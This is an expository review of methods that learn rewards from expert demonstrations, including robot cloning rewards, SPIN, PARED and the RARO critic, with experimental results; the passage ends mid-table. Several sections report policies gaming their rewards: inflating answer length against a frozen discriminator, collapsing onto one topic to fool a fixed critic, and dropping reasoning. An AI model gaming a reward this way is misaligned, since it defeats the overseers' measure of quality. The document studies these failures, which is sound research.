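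Economists face the same ambiguity when they infer workers' preferences from the jobs they choose. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the economists' standard model is equivalent to the one used in inverse reinforcement learning. One remedy from economics is to assume that the reward of one action is known in every state. Cao and colleagues showed that watching the expert in a second environment can also help. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the ambiguity remains if shaping the reward differently in the two environments can produce the same altered reward in both.

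### Letting a cloned robot practise

A robot can gain something from its clone's reward that a language model can't, because a robot doesn't know in advance where its actions lead. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) scores each action by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the clone to its probability under random choice. With ten possible actions, an action to which the clone gives 80% probability scores 2.1, and one to which it gives 2% scores −1.6. The clone is designed to choose at random in unfamiliar states, so every action there scores zero. Reinforcement learning then favours actions that keep the robot in familiar states or return it to them, which cloning doesn't do.

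They used this reward to improve pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, on six simulated tasks. Success at threading rose from 14% to 92%, and five of the six tasks ended at 90% or higher. The method made little progress on a long assembly task, the only task where cloning ten times as many demonstrations worked better. A real robot learned to push a cube along a track almost perfectly in about 28 minutes of practice. Training pi-0.5 on the same amount of additional expert data raised its success rate only to about 50%.

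The simulator gave the robots information that the demonstrations didn't, because it ended an attempt when the robot succeeded. Scherer and colleagues describe shifting the reward so that every step scores below zero, which makes finishing early worthwhile. This success signal alone doesn't explain the result, because a policy with the same starting point, demonstrations and success signal, but a reward of −1 per step, learned more slowly on all six tasks. ResFit, another method trained on the success signal, matched their method on three tasks and beat it on one.

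The quality of the clone limits the quality of the reward. Scherer and colleagues warn that a weak clone makes learning less efficient and that training reinforces the demonstrator's faults, such as hesitation.

### Measuring distance from the demonstrations

An older approach estimates which actions the expert might take in each state, without modelling how often. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, did this with two neural networks:

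1. Give the first network random weights and never train it. It converts each state-action pair into an arbitrary list of numbers.
2. Train the second network to reproduce these numbers for the demonstrated pairs.
3. Score any new pair as exp(−σL), where L is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs and σ sets how quickly the score falls.

The second network predicts well near the demonstrations and usually badly elsewhere. If σL is 0, the score is 1, and if σL is 3, it is 0.05. The second network could fit the training data and still match the first everywhere, in which case every pair would score 1. Wang and colleagues found that this doesn't happen with standard training methods. The lower scores away from the demonstrations therefore come from how neural networks generalise, since training uses no negative examples.

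The method was tested on simulated driving, with one human demonstration. All the policies were initialized with behavioral cloning. The table shows the average distance driven without a collision.

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1,033 |
| GAIL | 795 |
| Random Expert Distillation | 4,825 |
| Human driver (full track) | 7,485 |

Wang and colleagues' method also penalized ending a drive in an unfamiliar state, which may account for part of its lead. On five standard control tasks, it was broadly competitive with GAIL except on HalfCheetah, where it scored about a third lower. It needed to start from a cloned policy on two of these tasks. Later, *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that the method struggles when expert data are sparse, and *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) found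 that it struggles when the initial policy is far from the expert's.

In principle, this approach doesn't penalise an action just because the expert rarely chose it. But if the expert occasionally tries every action, the reward becomes useless because every action scores well. Wang and colleagues reply that enough data to reveal all these rare actions would also be enough for behavioural cloning.

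An even simpler reward is the distance from the robot's state to the nearest demonstrated state. Dong, Omori and Ross (2025) found in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* that this reward works well for scoring stored recordings. On six maze tasks, policies trained with it had a combined score of 404, compared with 390 for the true reward and 103 for cloning.

When robots practised nine manipulation tasks from scratch, the same reward led to no successes. A robot can score well by staying near the demonstration's starting position. Comparing each moment of the robot's attempt only with the corresponding stage of the demonstration raised average success to 46%, while a true reward given only on success reached 21%.

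Dong and colleagues conclude that the order of events is essential, but a method that ignores order and has to match the attempt to the whole demonstration reached 44%. For these tasks, it may be enough to prevent the robot from scoring well by matching only one part. With stored recordings, both methods that ignored order got worse with more demonstrations, because a state could match the wrong stage of a demonstration.

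### Scoring reasoning by the demonstrated answer

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning z before they answer, but demonstrations often contain an expert's answer y* and no reasoning. The model can instead write its own reasoning, which is scored by how probable it makes y*. Given a prompt x, the reward can be the probability itself, π(y*|x, z), or its logarithm. One of the baselines for RARO, a method that trains a critic instead, uses a reward of this kind.

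| Change in the probability of y* | Gain in probability reward | Gain in log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| 0.000001 to 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

The probability reward equals the chance that the model gives exactly the expert's answer. For long answers, this chance is so small that the reward provides almost no signal. Even if each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion.

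*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared both forms using two 3-billion-parameter models. On two sets of maths problems with short answers, the researchers also trained models with an ordinary correctness check. The table shows the share of problems solved when the model always picks its most probable next token.

| Model and test | Correctness check | Probability | Log-probability | SFT |
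|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7% | 44.2% | 43.3% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 18.3% |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3% | 38.7% | 37.9% | 11.5% |

Both rewards did about as well as the correctness check and far better than SFT. Much of the gap with SFT reflects the value of reasoning, not just the reward, because the SFT models answered without reasoning.

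When the models instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the log-probability reward did worse. Qwen scored 44% on MATH with it, compared with 53% with the probability reward and 55% with the correctness check. But training with the log-probability reward made the model much less confident in its wrong answers. Reducing the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to almost zero barely lowers the probability reward but greatly lowers the log-probability reward.

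Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested long answers, using mathematical proofs and general instructions. Models trained with the probability reward mostly failed to learn. Those trained with the log-probability reward predicted the expert's answers as well as SFT models did, but they almost stopped reasoning. On proofs, Llama's average chain of reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, which made the method nearly identical to SFT. Before training, longer reasoning already tended to make the expert's answer less probable, which may have started the decline. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made performance worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that in earlier work, models trained with a related reward eventually beat SFT on long answers, after training about ten times as long.

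For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted the expert's text. SFT trains for this directly, and the measure doesn't show whether the models' own answers were good. Reasoning that leads to a valid but different proof makes the expert's proof less probable, so it receives a low score. Short numerical answers largely avoid this problem, because correct solutions usually end in the same number even when the reasoning is unusual.

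## A small, readable reward from expert answers

An engineer can describe each answer by a few properties, such as its length and helpfulness, and reward answers whose properties resemble those of the expert's answer. This avoids penalising good answers for being worded differently from the expert's. Wiliński and colleagues take this approach in PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations). Its discriminator receives only eight numbers per answer, so an engineer can read its weights to see what it rewards.

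Like GAIL, PARED uses the model's own answers as negatives. Two 2024 methods had already done something similar with language models, but both had problems that PARED is designed to avoid.

### Demonstrations as preferred answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO; Rafailov and colleagues) trains a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward of an answer in the Bradley-Terry loss. Normally, a person or a stronger model has to pick the better answer in each pair. SPIN, introduced by Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, avoids this step by treating the demonstration y as the chosen answer and the model's own answer y′ as the rejected one.

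SPIN starts from a model that has been through SFT and repeats two steps:

1. The current model π_t answers the training prompts.
2. Training adjusts a new model π to minimise −log σ(gap), where the gap is β log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − β log(π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)).

At the start of a round, the two models are the same, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the demonstration's probability and halves the probability of the model's own answer, the gap grows to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22. The new model then generates the rejected answers for the next round.

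Chen and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, this process stops only when the model gives each answer as often as the expert does. SFT has the same target, so the rejected answers don't improve the best performance the model can reach. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by showing that SPIN is a form of adversarial imitation.

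The rejected answers can still help a model get closer to the target. Over four rounds, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, using prompts from the model's existing SFT data. Further SFT on that data added less than one point. Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human data, but they are dialogues generated by OpenAI's models.

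SPIN penalises the model's answers even when they are right. In a spreadsheet example from *FormulaSPIN* (2026), the demonstration is SUM(A1:A5), and SPIN lowers the probability of A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, even though it gives the same total. GAIL likewise penalises a robot that has learned to succeed. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) adds that SPIN's training can become unstable from round to round. SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between the demonstration and the rejected answer, so it can fall even while the demonstration becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster.

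### Contrasting two stages of one model

A discriminator may also learn who wrote an answer instead of how good it is. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) used GPT-4 demonstrations to train two much weaker models, GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. They warn that a discriminator could tell GPT-4's answers from a weaker model's by verb choice or formatting alone.

They therefore fine-tuned the weak model on the demonstrations first, then trained a reward model with the fine-tuned model's answers as positives and the initial model's answers as negatives. Both sets come from versions of one model, so they differ mostly in what fine-tuning changed. With unlimited data, the reward is log(π_SFT(y|x)/π_initial(y|x)). Li and colleagues' reward from two checkpoints has the same form, and both rewards favor whatever fine-tuning changed, including any flaws it introduced.

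Sun and van der Schaar tested their reward models with best-of-N selection, in which the policy generates N answers and the reward model picks one. The reward model built from two stages of training picked better answers than the reward models that used the demonstrations as positives. On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred its picks 68% of the time and the SFT model's ordinary answers 18% of the time. The figures for a reward model trained on preference comparisons were 49% and 25%. On helpfulness, both reward models won more than 93% of the time. GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

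They also ran DPO with demonstrations as the chosen answers and the initial model's answers as the rejected ones. This worked better than DPO on the original preference data. The quality of GPT-4's answers probably accounts for much of the difference, since SFT on the preferred answers in the original data brought almost no improvement.

### Eight numbers for each answer

PARED keeps the original demonstrations as positives and instead limits the information that the discriminator receives.

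| Feature | How PARED measures it |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A language model, Gemma 3 27B, rates the answer from 1 to 10, and PARED divides by 10 |
| Harmlessness | The same model gives a separate rating on the same scale |
| Five topic proportions | A statistical topic model estimates them from the words in the answer, and they add up to 1 |
| Length | Number of tokens divided by 2,048 |

The discriminator also receives the square of each feature and the product of every pair. This makes 8 + 8 + 28 = 44 inputs, u₁ to u₄₄, which it combines as

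D = σ(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₄₄u₄₄ + b).

The products let one feature change the effect of another. For example, extra length can count for more in a harmless answer than in a harmful one. Training sets the weights so that D is high for demonstrations and low for the model's own answers, with a penalty on large weights.

The reward is log D. It approaches 0 as D approaches 1, so an answer that already looks like the expert's can earn little additional reward. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), grows without limit as D approaches 1.

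Wiliński and colleagues show that the best such discriminator is no better than chance exactly when every input has the same average for the expert and the model. Differences that the features don't capture have no effect on the reward. If Gemma gives the same ratings to a correct explanation and a subtly wrong one of the same length and topic, both earn the same reward.

### Scoring two answers by hand

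Suppose an adult asks how to remove a stuck screw and gets two answers. Both cover the same topics and are rated 8 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness. One has 512 tokens, which gives it a length feature of 0.25, and the other has 1,536, which gives it 0.75. The weights below come from a discriminator that Wiliński and colleagues fitted for adult users. The example leaves out interactions between length and topic.

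| Input | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2.566 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| Length squared | 2.754 | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Helpfulness × length | −1.775 | −0.36 | −1.07 |
| Harmlessness × length | 2.677 | 0.54 | 1.61 |
| Total | | 0.99 | 4.01 |

The other inputs are the same for both answers. If their contribution plus b is −1, the short answer has D = σ(−0.01) = 0.50 and a reward of −0.70. The long answer has D = σ(3.01) = 0.95 and a reward of −0.05. The model can get almost the maximum reward by writing an answer that is three times as long but no more helpful.

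### Telling sources apart and choosing well

Wiliński and colleagues took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of requests that test helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, answering each prompt once under instructions for adults and once under stricter instructions for children. Each audience had its own discriminator.

They first tested whether the discriminators could tell GPT-5.1's answers to new prompts from GPT-OSS-20B's. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. They then used the discriminators' scores to choose the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each chosen answer with a random one of the other 15. Excluding ties, the chosen answer won only 54.1% of the time for adults and 62.7% for children. A selector that always picked the judge's favourite would win 100% of the time.

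The two tests measure different abilities. The AUC test compares answers from two models, so any difference between their usual answers helps tell them apart, even one unrelated to quality. In best-of-16 selection, one model wrote all the candidates, so these differences are of little use. A control experiment supports this explanation. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one under the expert instructions and one under neutral instructions, the AUC over both audiences fell from 0.875 to 0.676.

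The ratings are also coarse. Helpfulness and harmlessness are scored in whole numbers from 1 to 10, so several of the 16 candidates probably tie on both, and only length and topic can separate them. The children's discriminator may have done better because the candidates came from eight different instructions, some of which asked for extra caution. The expert instructions for children require refusing anything even slightly controversial, so caution was a useful sign of a good answer.

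*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar gap when GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing answers by these scores gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would give.

Most of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. In about two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score. On a separate set of pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

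### Training with the reward

A reward that selects poorly among 16 answers may still be useful in training, where small improvements can add up over many updates. PARED repeats these steps 1,250 times:

1. The policy writes four answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. After a short warm-up, the discriminator is fitted again. Half of the weight goes to the original data, and half to the policy's answers from the last 30 steps and the matching demonstrations, with newer answers counting more.
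3. Each answer earns log D, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers to each prompt more probable. A KL penalty with β = 0.01 holds the policy near its starting point.

Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot model. Gemini compared its answers with those of the untrained model, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. If the verdicts differed, the pair counted as a tie. The table shows win rates over both audiences, excluding ties.

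| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| DPO alone | 46.9% | not tested |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | not tested |

With 4,000 demonstrations, cloning beat PARED alone, and cloning followed by PARED did best. With 500, PARED alone beat cloning, and cloning before PARED added only about a point.

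The results also differ by audience. PARED alone beat SFT for adults with either number of demonstrations (75% to 72%, and 68% to 47%), while SFT won for children (86% to 69%, and 69% to 61%). Many of the demonstrations for children are gentle refusals that refer the child to a trusted adult. A model can probably learn this pattern by copying a few hundred examples, whereas good answers for adults vary more.

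The comparison with DPO is less clear. After SFT, the two methods' 95% intervals overlap, and nobody compared the two models' answers directly. DPO also used a fixed set of rejected answers, while PARED received new ones throughout training. SPIN, which also updates its rejected answers, would have been a closer match to PARED.

Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different model, Gemma 3 4B, and with a different dataset, UltraFeedback, for which DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the demonstrations. Each repeat used 4,000 demonstrations.

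| Model and prompts | SFT | PARED alone | SFT, then PARED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemma, HH-RLHF | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

Training with PARED after SFT improved on SFT alone in all three settings. In a direct comparison on Gemma, the model trained with both beat the SFT model 65.9% of the time, but most of the gain was on answers for children. On UltraFeedback, PARED did better without SFT first, so the results don't establish which starting point is best.

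### Exploiting length

To test whether refitting matters, Wiliński and colleagues froze the discriminator after its first fit and trained the SFT model against it. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC fell to 0.076, meaning the discriminator almost always rated the policy's answers as more expert-like than the expert's. The policy had exploited the discriminator's weights on length, as happens with the long answer in the worked example.

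With refitting, long answers from the policy enter the discriminator's training data as negatives, so length stops earning extra reward. The average answer reached only 648 tokens. The win rate over the untrained model was 85.8%, compared with 58.1% for the frozen version, and the judge preferred the refitted version in 84% of direct comparisons. Freezing the discriminator didn't cause similar growth in length when training started from the original model without SFT.

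Removing length from the features also solved the problem. Frozen and refitted discriminators then produced win rates between 83.2% and 84.6%, with or without SFT first. These figures come from a separate round of judging, so comparing them with the 72.1% for PARED alone is risky, but they suggest that the length feature may have lowered PARED's win rate without SFT first.

### Judgements of quality from outside

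Two of PARED's eight features are judgements of helpfulness and safety, and they come from Gemma 3 27B rather than from the demonstrations. The expert's instructions include the same two goals, and the final judge's instructions put them first. PARED therefore starts with features that closely match what the test measures.

Wiliński and colleagues tested these ratings alone with a direct-reward baseline, which trains the policy on the plain average of the two ratings and has no discriminator. This baseline uses demonstrations only when the policy is first trained with SFT.

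| Training on HH-RLHF | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward alone | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

On Gemma, the direct reward did much better than PARED, both with and without SFT. On Qwen without SFT, the two were equal, so the demonstrations added nothing measurable to the reward. PARED had a clear lead only on Qwen after SFT, possibly because it can weight helpfulness and harmlessness differently for adults and children, while the direct reward always weights them equally.

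That lead doesn't seem to come from closer imitation. While PARED trained the SFT version of Qwen, a measure of the distance between the model's eight features and the expert's rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236. Without SFT first, the distance fell by 69%, but the final win rate was lower.

Wiliński and colleagues also fitted a discriminator using only length and topics, without the two ratings. Its scores on new answers had a correlation of 0.94 with length for adults and 0.92 for children, so as a reward it would mostly have favored longer answers. They didn't report how well a policy trained on this reward would do.

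### Learning style without correctness

A larger discriminator could score the text directly, without another model's ratings. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained such discriminators on human stories and bug fixes. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone made training more stable. As with PARED's features, the engineer has to decide in advance which properties matter.

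For bug fixes, Damani and colleagues had 22,000 human examples and could run tests to check whether a fix worked. A policy trained only on the discriminator's score learned to make small edits, as people do, but its fixes were no more likely to work. A policy trained only on the tests fixed more bugs but tended to rewrite the whole program. Multiplying the two rewards, so that a fix earned the discriminator's score only if it passed the tests, raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small.

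The size of an edit can be measured from the text alone, but checking whether a fix is correct requires working out what the program does when it runs. The discriminator gave its score without writing out any reasoning about the program. If it had learned to recognise working fixes, its score would have raised accuracy without the tests.

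## A critic that compares expert and model reasoning

A critic that reasons before giving a verdict might catch less obvious errors, such as a bug fix that looks right but fails its tests. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses such a critic in Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO). The policy writes a chain of reasoning and then an answer. The critic receives this answer and an expert's answer to the same question, writes out its reasoning about both, and identifies which one is the expert's. The demonstrations contain no reasoning, and the critic doesn't receive the policy's chain of reasoning.

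### Maximum likelihood with hidden reasoning

SFT raises the log-probability of the expert's answer y* to a question x. If the policy writes reasoning z first, that probability is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to the answer:

π(y*|x) = sum over all z of π(z, y*|x).

There are far too many chains to add up. Cai and colleagues avoid the sum by adjusting a reward and letting reinforcement learning find the reasoning. For any reward r, the log-probability of the expert's answer under the best KL-regularised policy π_r is

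log π_ref(y*|x) + r(x, y*)/β − log Z(x).

Now change the reward model's parameters slightly. The first term stays the same. Z(x) adds up π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, so its logarithm changes by the average change in r/β, with each answer weighted by its probability under π_r. The log-probability of the expert's answer therefore changes by

(1/β) · [change in r(x, y*) − average change in r(x, y) over the policy's answers].

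Training should raise the scores of expert answers and lower the scores of the policy's answers. Suppose the expert always answers A, while the policy answers A 30% of the time and B 70%. Ignoring the factor 1/β, the push on A's score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the push on B's score is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. Both are zero when the policy always answers A.

In general, the scores stop changing when the policy gives each answer as often as the expert does. SFT has the same target, so any advantage of RARO must come from how it reaches that target. RARO's policy trains on its own attempts and can discover reasoning that nobody demonstrated.

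Finding π_r exactly after every change in the reward would take too long, so the method uses the current policy in its place. The reward of an answer is the probability that the critic labels it "expert". With this choice, the formula above becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning objective for the critic, which receives a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The critic can then learn to reason through reinforcement learning, as the policy does.

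### Pairs and ties

A critic that evaluates one answer at a time has a harder task as the policy improves. Once the policy matches the expert, the critic can do no better than chance. If it labels 16 attempts at a question at random, about eight receive a reward, and the update reinforces those attempts whether or not they were better than the rest. Cai and colleagues observed this kind of noise in training.

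They therefore give the critic both answers and let it call a tie. The rewards are

critic's reward = 1 if it picks the expert's answer, τ_crit if it calls a tie, 0 otherwise;

policy's reward = 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer, τ_pol if it calls a tie, 0 otherwise.

For the mathematical tasks, τ_crit is 0.55 and τ_pol is 0.6. The critic therefore gets a higher expected reward from calling a tie than from choosing an answer, unless it has more than a 55% chance of picking the expert's. If it calls a tie on all 16 attempts in a group, the policy receives a reward of 0.6 for each. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the group average, so equal rewards leave the policy unchanged.

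The derivation from maximum likelihood covers only the single-answer critic. The comparison and the tie rewards are practical fixes with no comparable proof. The critic also earns its reward for identifying the expert's answer, regardless of any instructions about quality. If the policy writes a better answer than the expert's, a critic that recognises the expert's style still earns a reward of 1 by choosing the expert's answer.

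### One puzzle through a training step

Countdown puzzles ask for an expression that uses four given numbers once each and equals 24. Cai and colleagues show their critic comparing two answers for the numbers 20, 45, 10 and 23:

- (45 − 23) + (20 / 10)
- (20 + 45 × 2) − 23

The critic calculates that the first equals 22 + 2 = 24 and the second equals 110 − 23 = 87, and it picks the first. If the first is the expert's, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the policy receives 0.

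The policy makes 16 attempts at each puzzle. Suppose four are correct, and the critic labels those four as ties and rejects the other twelve. The average reward is 4 × 0.6 / 16 = 0.15. The correct attempts' rewards are 0.45 above average and the others' are 0.15 below, so the update makes the reasoning and answers in the four correct attempts more probable.

One language model serves as both the policy and the critic, and each update trains it for both roles. Half of the critic's comparisons use the latest attempts, and half use older ones from a replay buffer. Without the older ones, the policy can return to a trick that the critic no longer detects.

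### Results against copying and a verifier

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models, which don't normally write long reasoning. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown demonstrations, and the researchers dropped any puzzle it couldn't solve. DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems with short reference answers. For poetry, the researchers took about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged whether the model's poem was better than the published one. The verifier column gives results for reinforcement learning with a true correctness check.

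| Task and model size | Untrained | SFT | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry win rate, 1.5B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 7.8% | – |
| Poetry win rate, 3B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 17.2% | – |
| Poetry win rate, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

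RARO beat SFT on every task and at every size tested. Much of the gap in mathematics again comes from reasoning, since the SFT models answered directly. At 3B and 7B, the SFT models did slightly worse on DeepMath than the untrained models. On Countdown, RARO solved 33.1% of the puzzles with a limit of 256 tokens, fewer than SFT, and 61.3% with a limit of 4,096.

In one published example with the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6, the model reaches 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) = 24 on its 20th attempt, after wrongly describing both 36 and 50 as "too low". The reward does not correct such errors because the critic receives only the final expression.

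Methods that also let the model reason make a fairer comparison. On DeepMath at 7B, rewarding reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable reached 49.3%, about 8 points below RARO. Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (*SoftmaxGRPO*, 2026) tried an even simpler reward at 1.5B, the textual similarity between the model's answer and the expert's. This reward reached 45.1% on Countdown and 38.5% on DeepMath with standard GRPO, and 48.4% and 39.7% with their modified version. RARO beats the modified version by only 1.6 points on DeepMath, which is within the margin of error. A critic may add little when answers are short and correct ones look alike.

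For DeepMath, a program can check new answers against the same reference answers that serve as demonstrations. At 7B, RARO scored 8.7 points lower than training with this verifier because a model had to learn to judge what the program could check. On Countdown, RARO also needed more training steps than the verifier, and each step took 15% longer. Its accuracy there fell from 54.4% at 1.5B to 49.7% at 3B, and training with the verifier showed a similar fall.

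Poetry is closer to the intended use, because no program can check a poem, but the evidence is weaker. GPT-5 wrote the prompts and did the judging, and Cai and colleagues report no human ratings. Rewards and validation scores fluctuated during training but trended upward overall. The critic's published explanation for one choice between two poems is barely coherent, and praises one of them as "static and inventive". Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't extract a stable set of criteria from the critic, which may prefer very different answers at different points in training.

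### What each part contributes

Cai and colleagues removed one part of RARO at a time and trained the 1.5B model on DeepMath again.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

RARO does no better than SFT (35.7%) if either written reasoning or the replay buffer is removed. Without reasoning, the critic labeled every pair a tie, so the policy had nothing to learn from. Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually labeled every pair a tie as well. Each result has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the benefit of sharing one model is uncertain.

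Even in the full method, the critic labeled about 70% of comparisons ties after the first 150 steps. The finished policy solves only 41% of the test problems, so many of these ties probably paired a right answer with a wrong one. The critic seems to miss many errors, but its other verdicts are informative enough to train on.

### Choosing among answers with the critic

The trained critic can also pick the best of several answers from the policy. Cai and colleagues do this with a knockout tournament. The policy generates 16 answers, the critic compares them in pairs, and the winners go through to the next round. A tournament has 15 matches, and four runs of the critic decide each one, for a total of 60 runs.

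On DeepMath, the tournament raised the 7B model's accuracy from about 58% to 68.4%. On Countdown, it raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 54.4% to 75.0%, while the verifier-trained model reached 71.0% under the same settings. On poetry, the 7B model's win rate stayed at 25.0%.

The tournament tests the critic more strictly than training does, because both answers come from the policy and recognising the expert's style no longer helps. A critic that can do arithmetic can still find the correct expression. The poetry result suggests that the critic had learned to tell published poems from the model's but had learned little about which of the model's poems GPT-5 would prefer.

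### Judging one answer at a time

Bou and colleagues trained a judge that scores single answers and writes no reasoning, yet it didn't break down as the policy improved. On multiplication, its accuracy at telling reference answers from the model's fell almost to 50%, but it still gave higher scores to answers with smaller errors.

The difference may lie in how the two methods turn a judgement into a reward. RARO uses its critic's verdict, while Bou and colleagues use the judge's probability directly. Suppose the judge gives a correct product a probability of 0.51 and a wrong one 0.47. Verdicts drawn with these probabilities would be almost random, but the probabilities themselves always rank the correct product higher. The version of GRPO that Bou and colleagues use also divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so even small differences can provide a useful training signal.

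Size matters too. The table shows results with a judge no larger than the policy and with the best larger judge.

| Task | SFT | Judge of equal size | Larger judge | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6B policy | 0.5% | 86.1% | 94.9% (4B) | 93.8% |
| Countdown as code, 1.7B policy | 44.9% | 71.8% | 87.8% (32B) | 85.8% |
| Chemical formulas, 8B policy | 94.5% | 77.3% | 81.6% (32B) | 67.9% |

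RARO's critic is always the same size as its policy, which may explain why the critic needed a comparison answer and written reasoning. Bou and colleagues didn't train a pairwise judge, so their results don't separate the effect of size from the effect of scoring answers one at a time. They also trained longer with the judge than with the verifier.

SFT was clearly best at the chemical formula task, which is to count the atoms in a molecule from its written structure. 18,000 examples were enough for the model to learn to do this without reasoning.

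The instructions for these judges contain information that the demonstrations don't. For the coding puzzle, the instructions list the rules a valid solution must follow, and for multiplication they describe the reference answer as the exact product. RARO's mathematics critic is likewise instructed to determine which answer is correct. A large judge may already be able to check such answers, in which case training mostly teaches it to use that ability.

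Bou and colleagues also tested much larger models, a 32B policy and a 235B judge, on writing abstracts for grant proposals. People who had or were working towards a biomedical PhD were shown a real abstract and a generated one, and tried to identify the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time when the abstract came from the trained policy, compared with 44% before training and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Five language models chose wrongly less often, 35% of the time on average, and this rate rose and fell during training. The test measures how closely the abstracts resemble funded proposals, not whether the science is good. The policy was given only a title, so it invented its preliminary findings.

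A policy can exploit a pairwise critic that stops learning. In another experiment, Bou and colleagues used a fixed model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the critic to compare each generated research abstract with a real biomedical one. The policy's reward climbed steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When they kept training the critic, the policy wrote varied biomedical abstracts.

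### Corrupted expert reasoning

Some demonstrations include the expert's reasoning, and a critic could learn to score each step of it. But if the critic treats all expert reasoning as good and all of the model's as bad, it can succeed by recognising who wrote the text. It would also mark the model's correct solutions as failures, as GAIL does with a robot's successes. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called R-AIRL, which sorts the model's attempts by whether the final answer agrees with the expert's and adds copies of the expert's reasoning with errors inserted.

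Suppose someone has three boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 6. The critic's training data might contain these four solutions:

| | Marked as good | Marked as bad |
|---|---|---|
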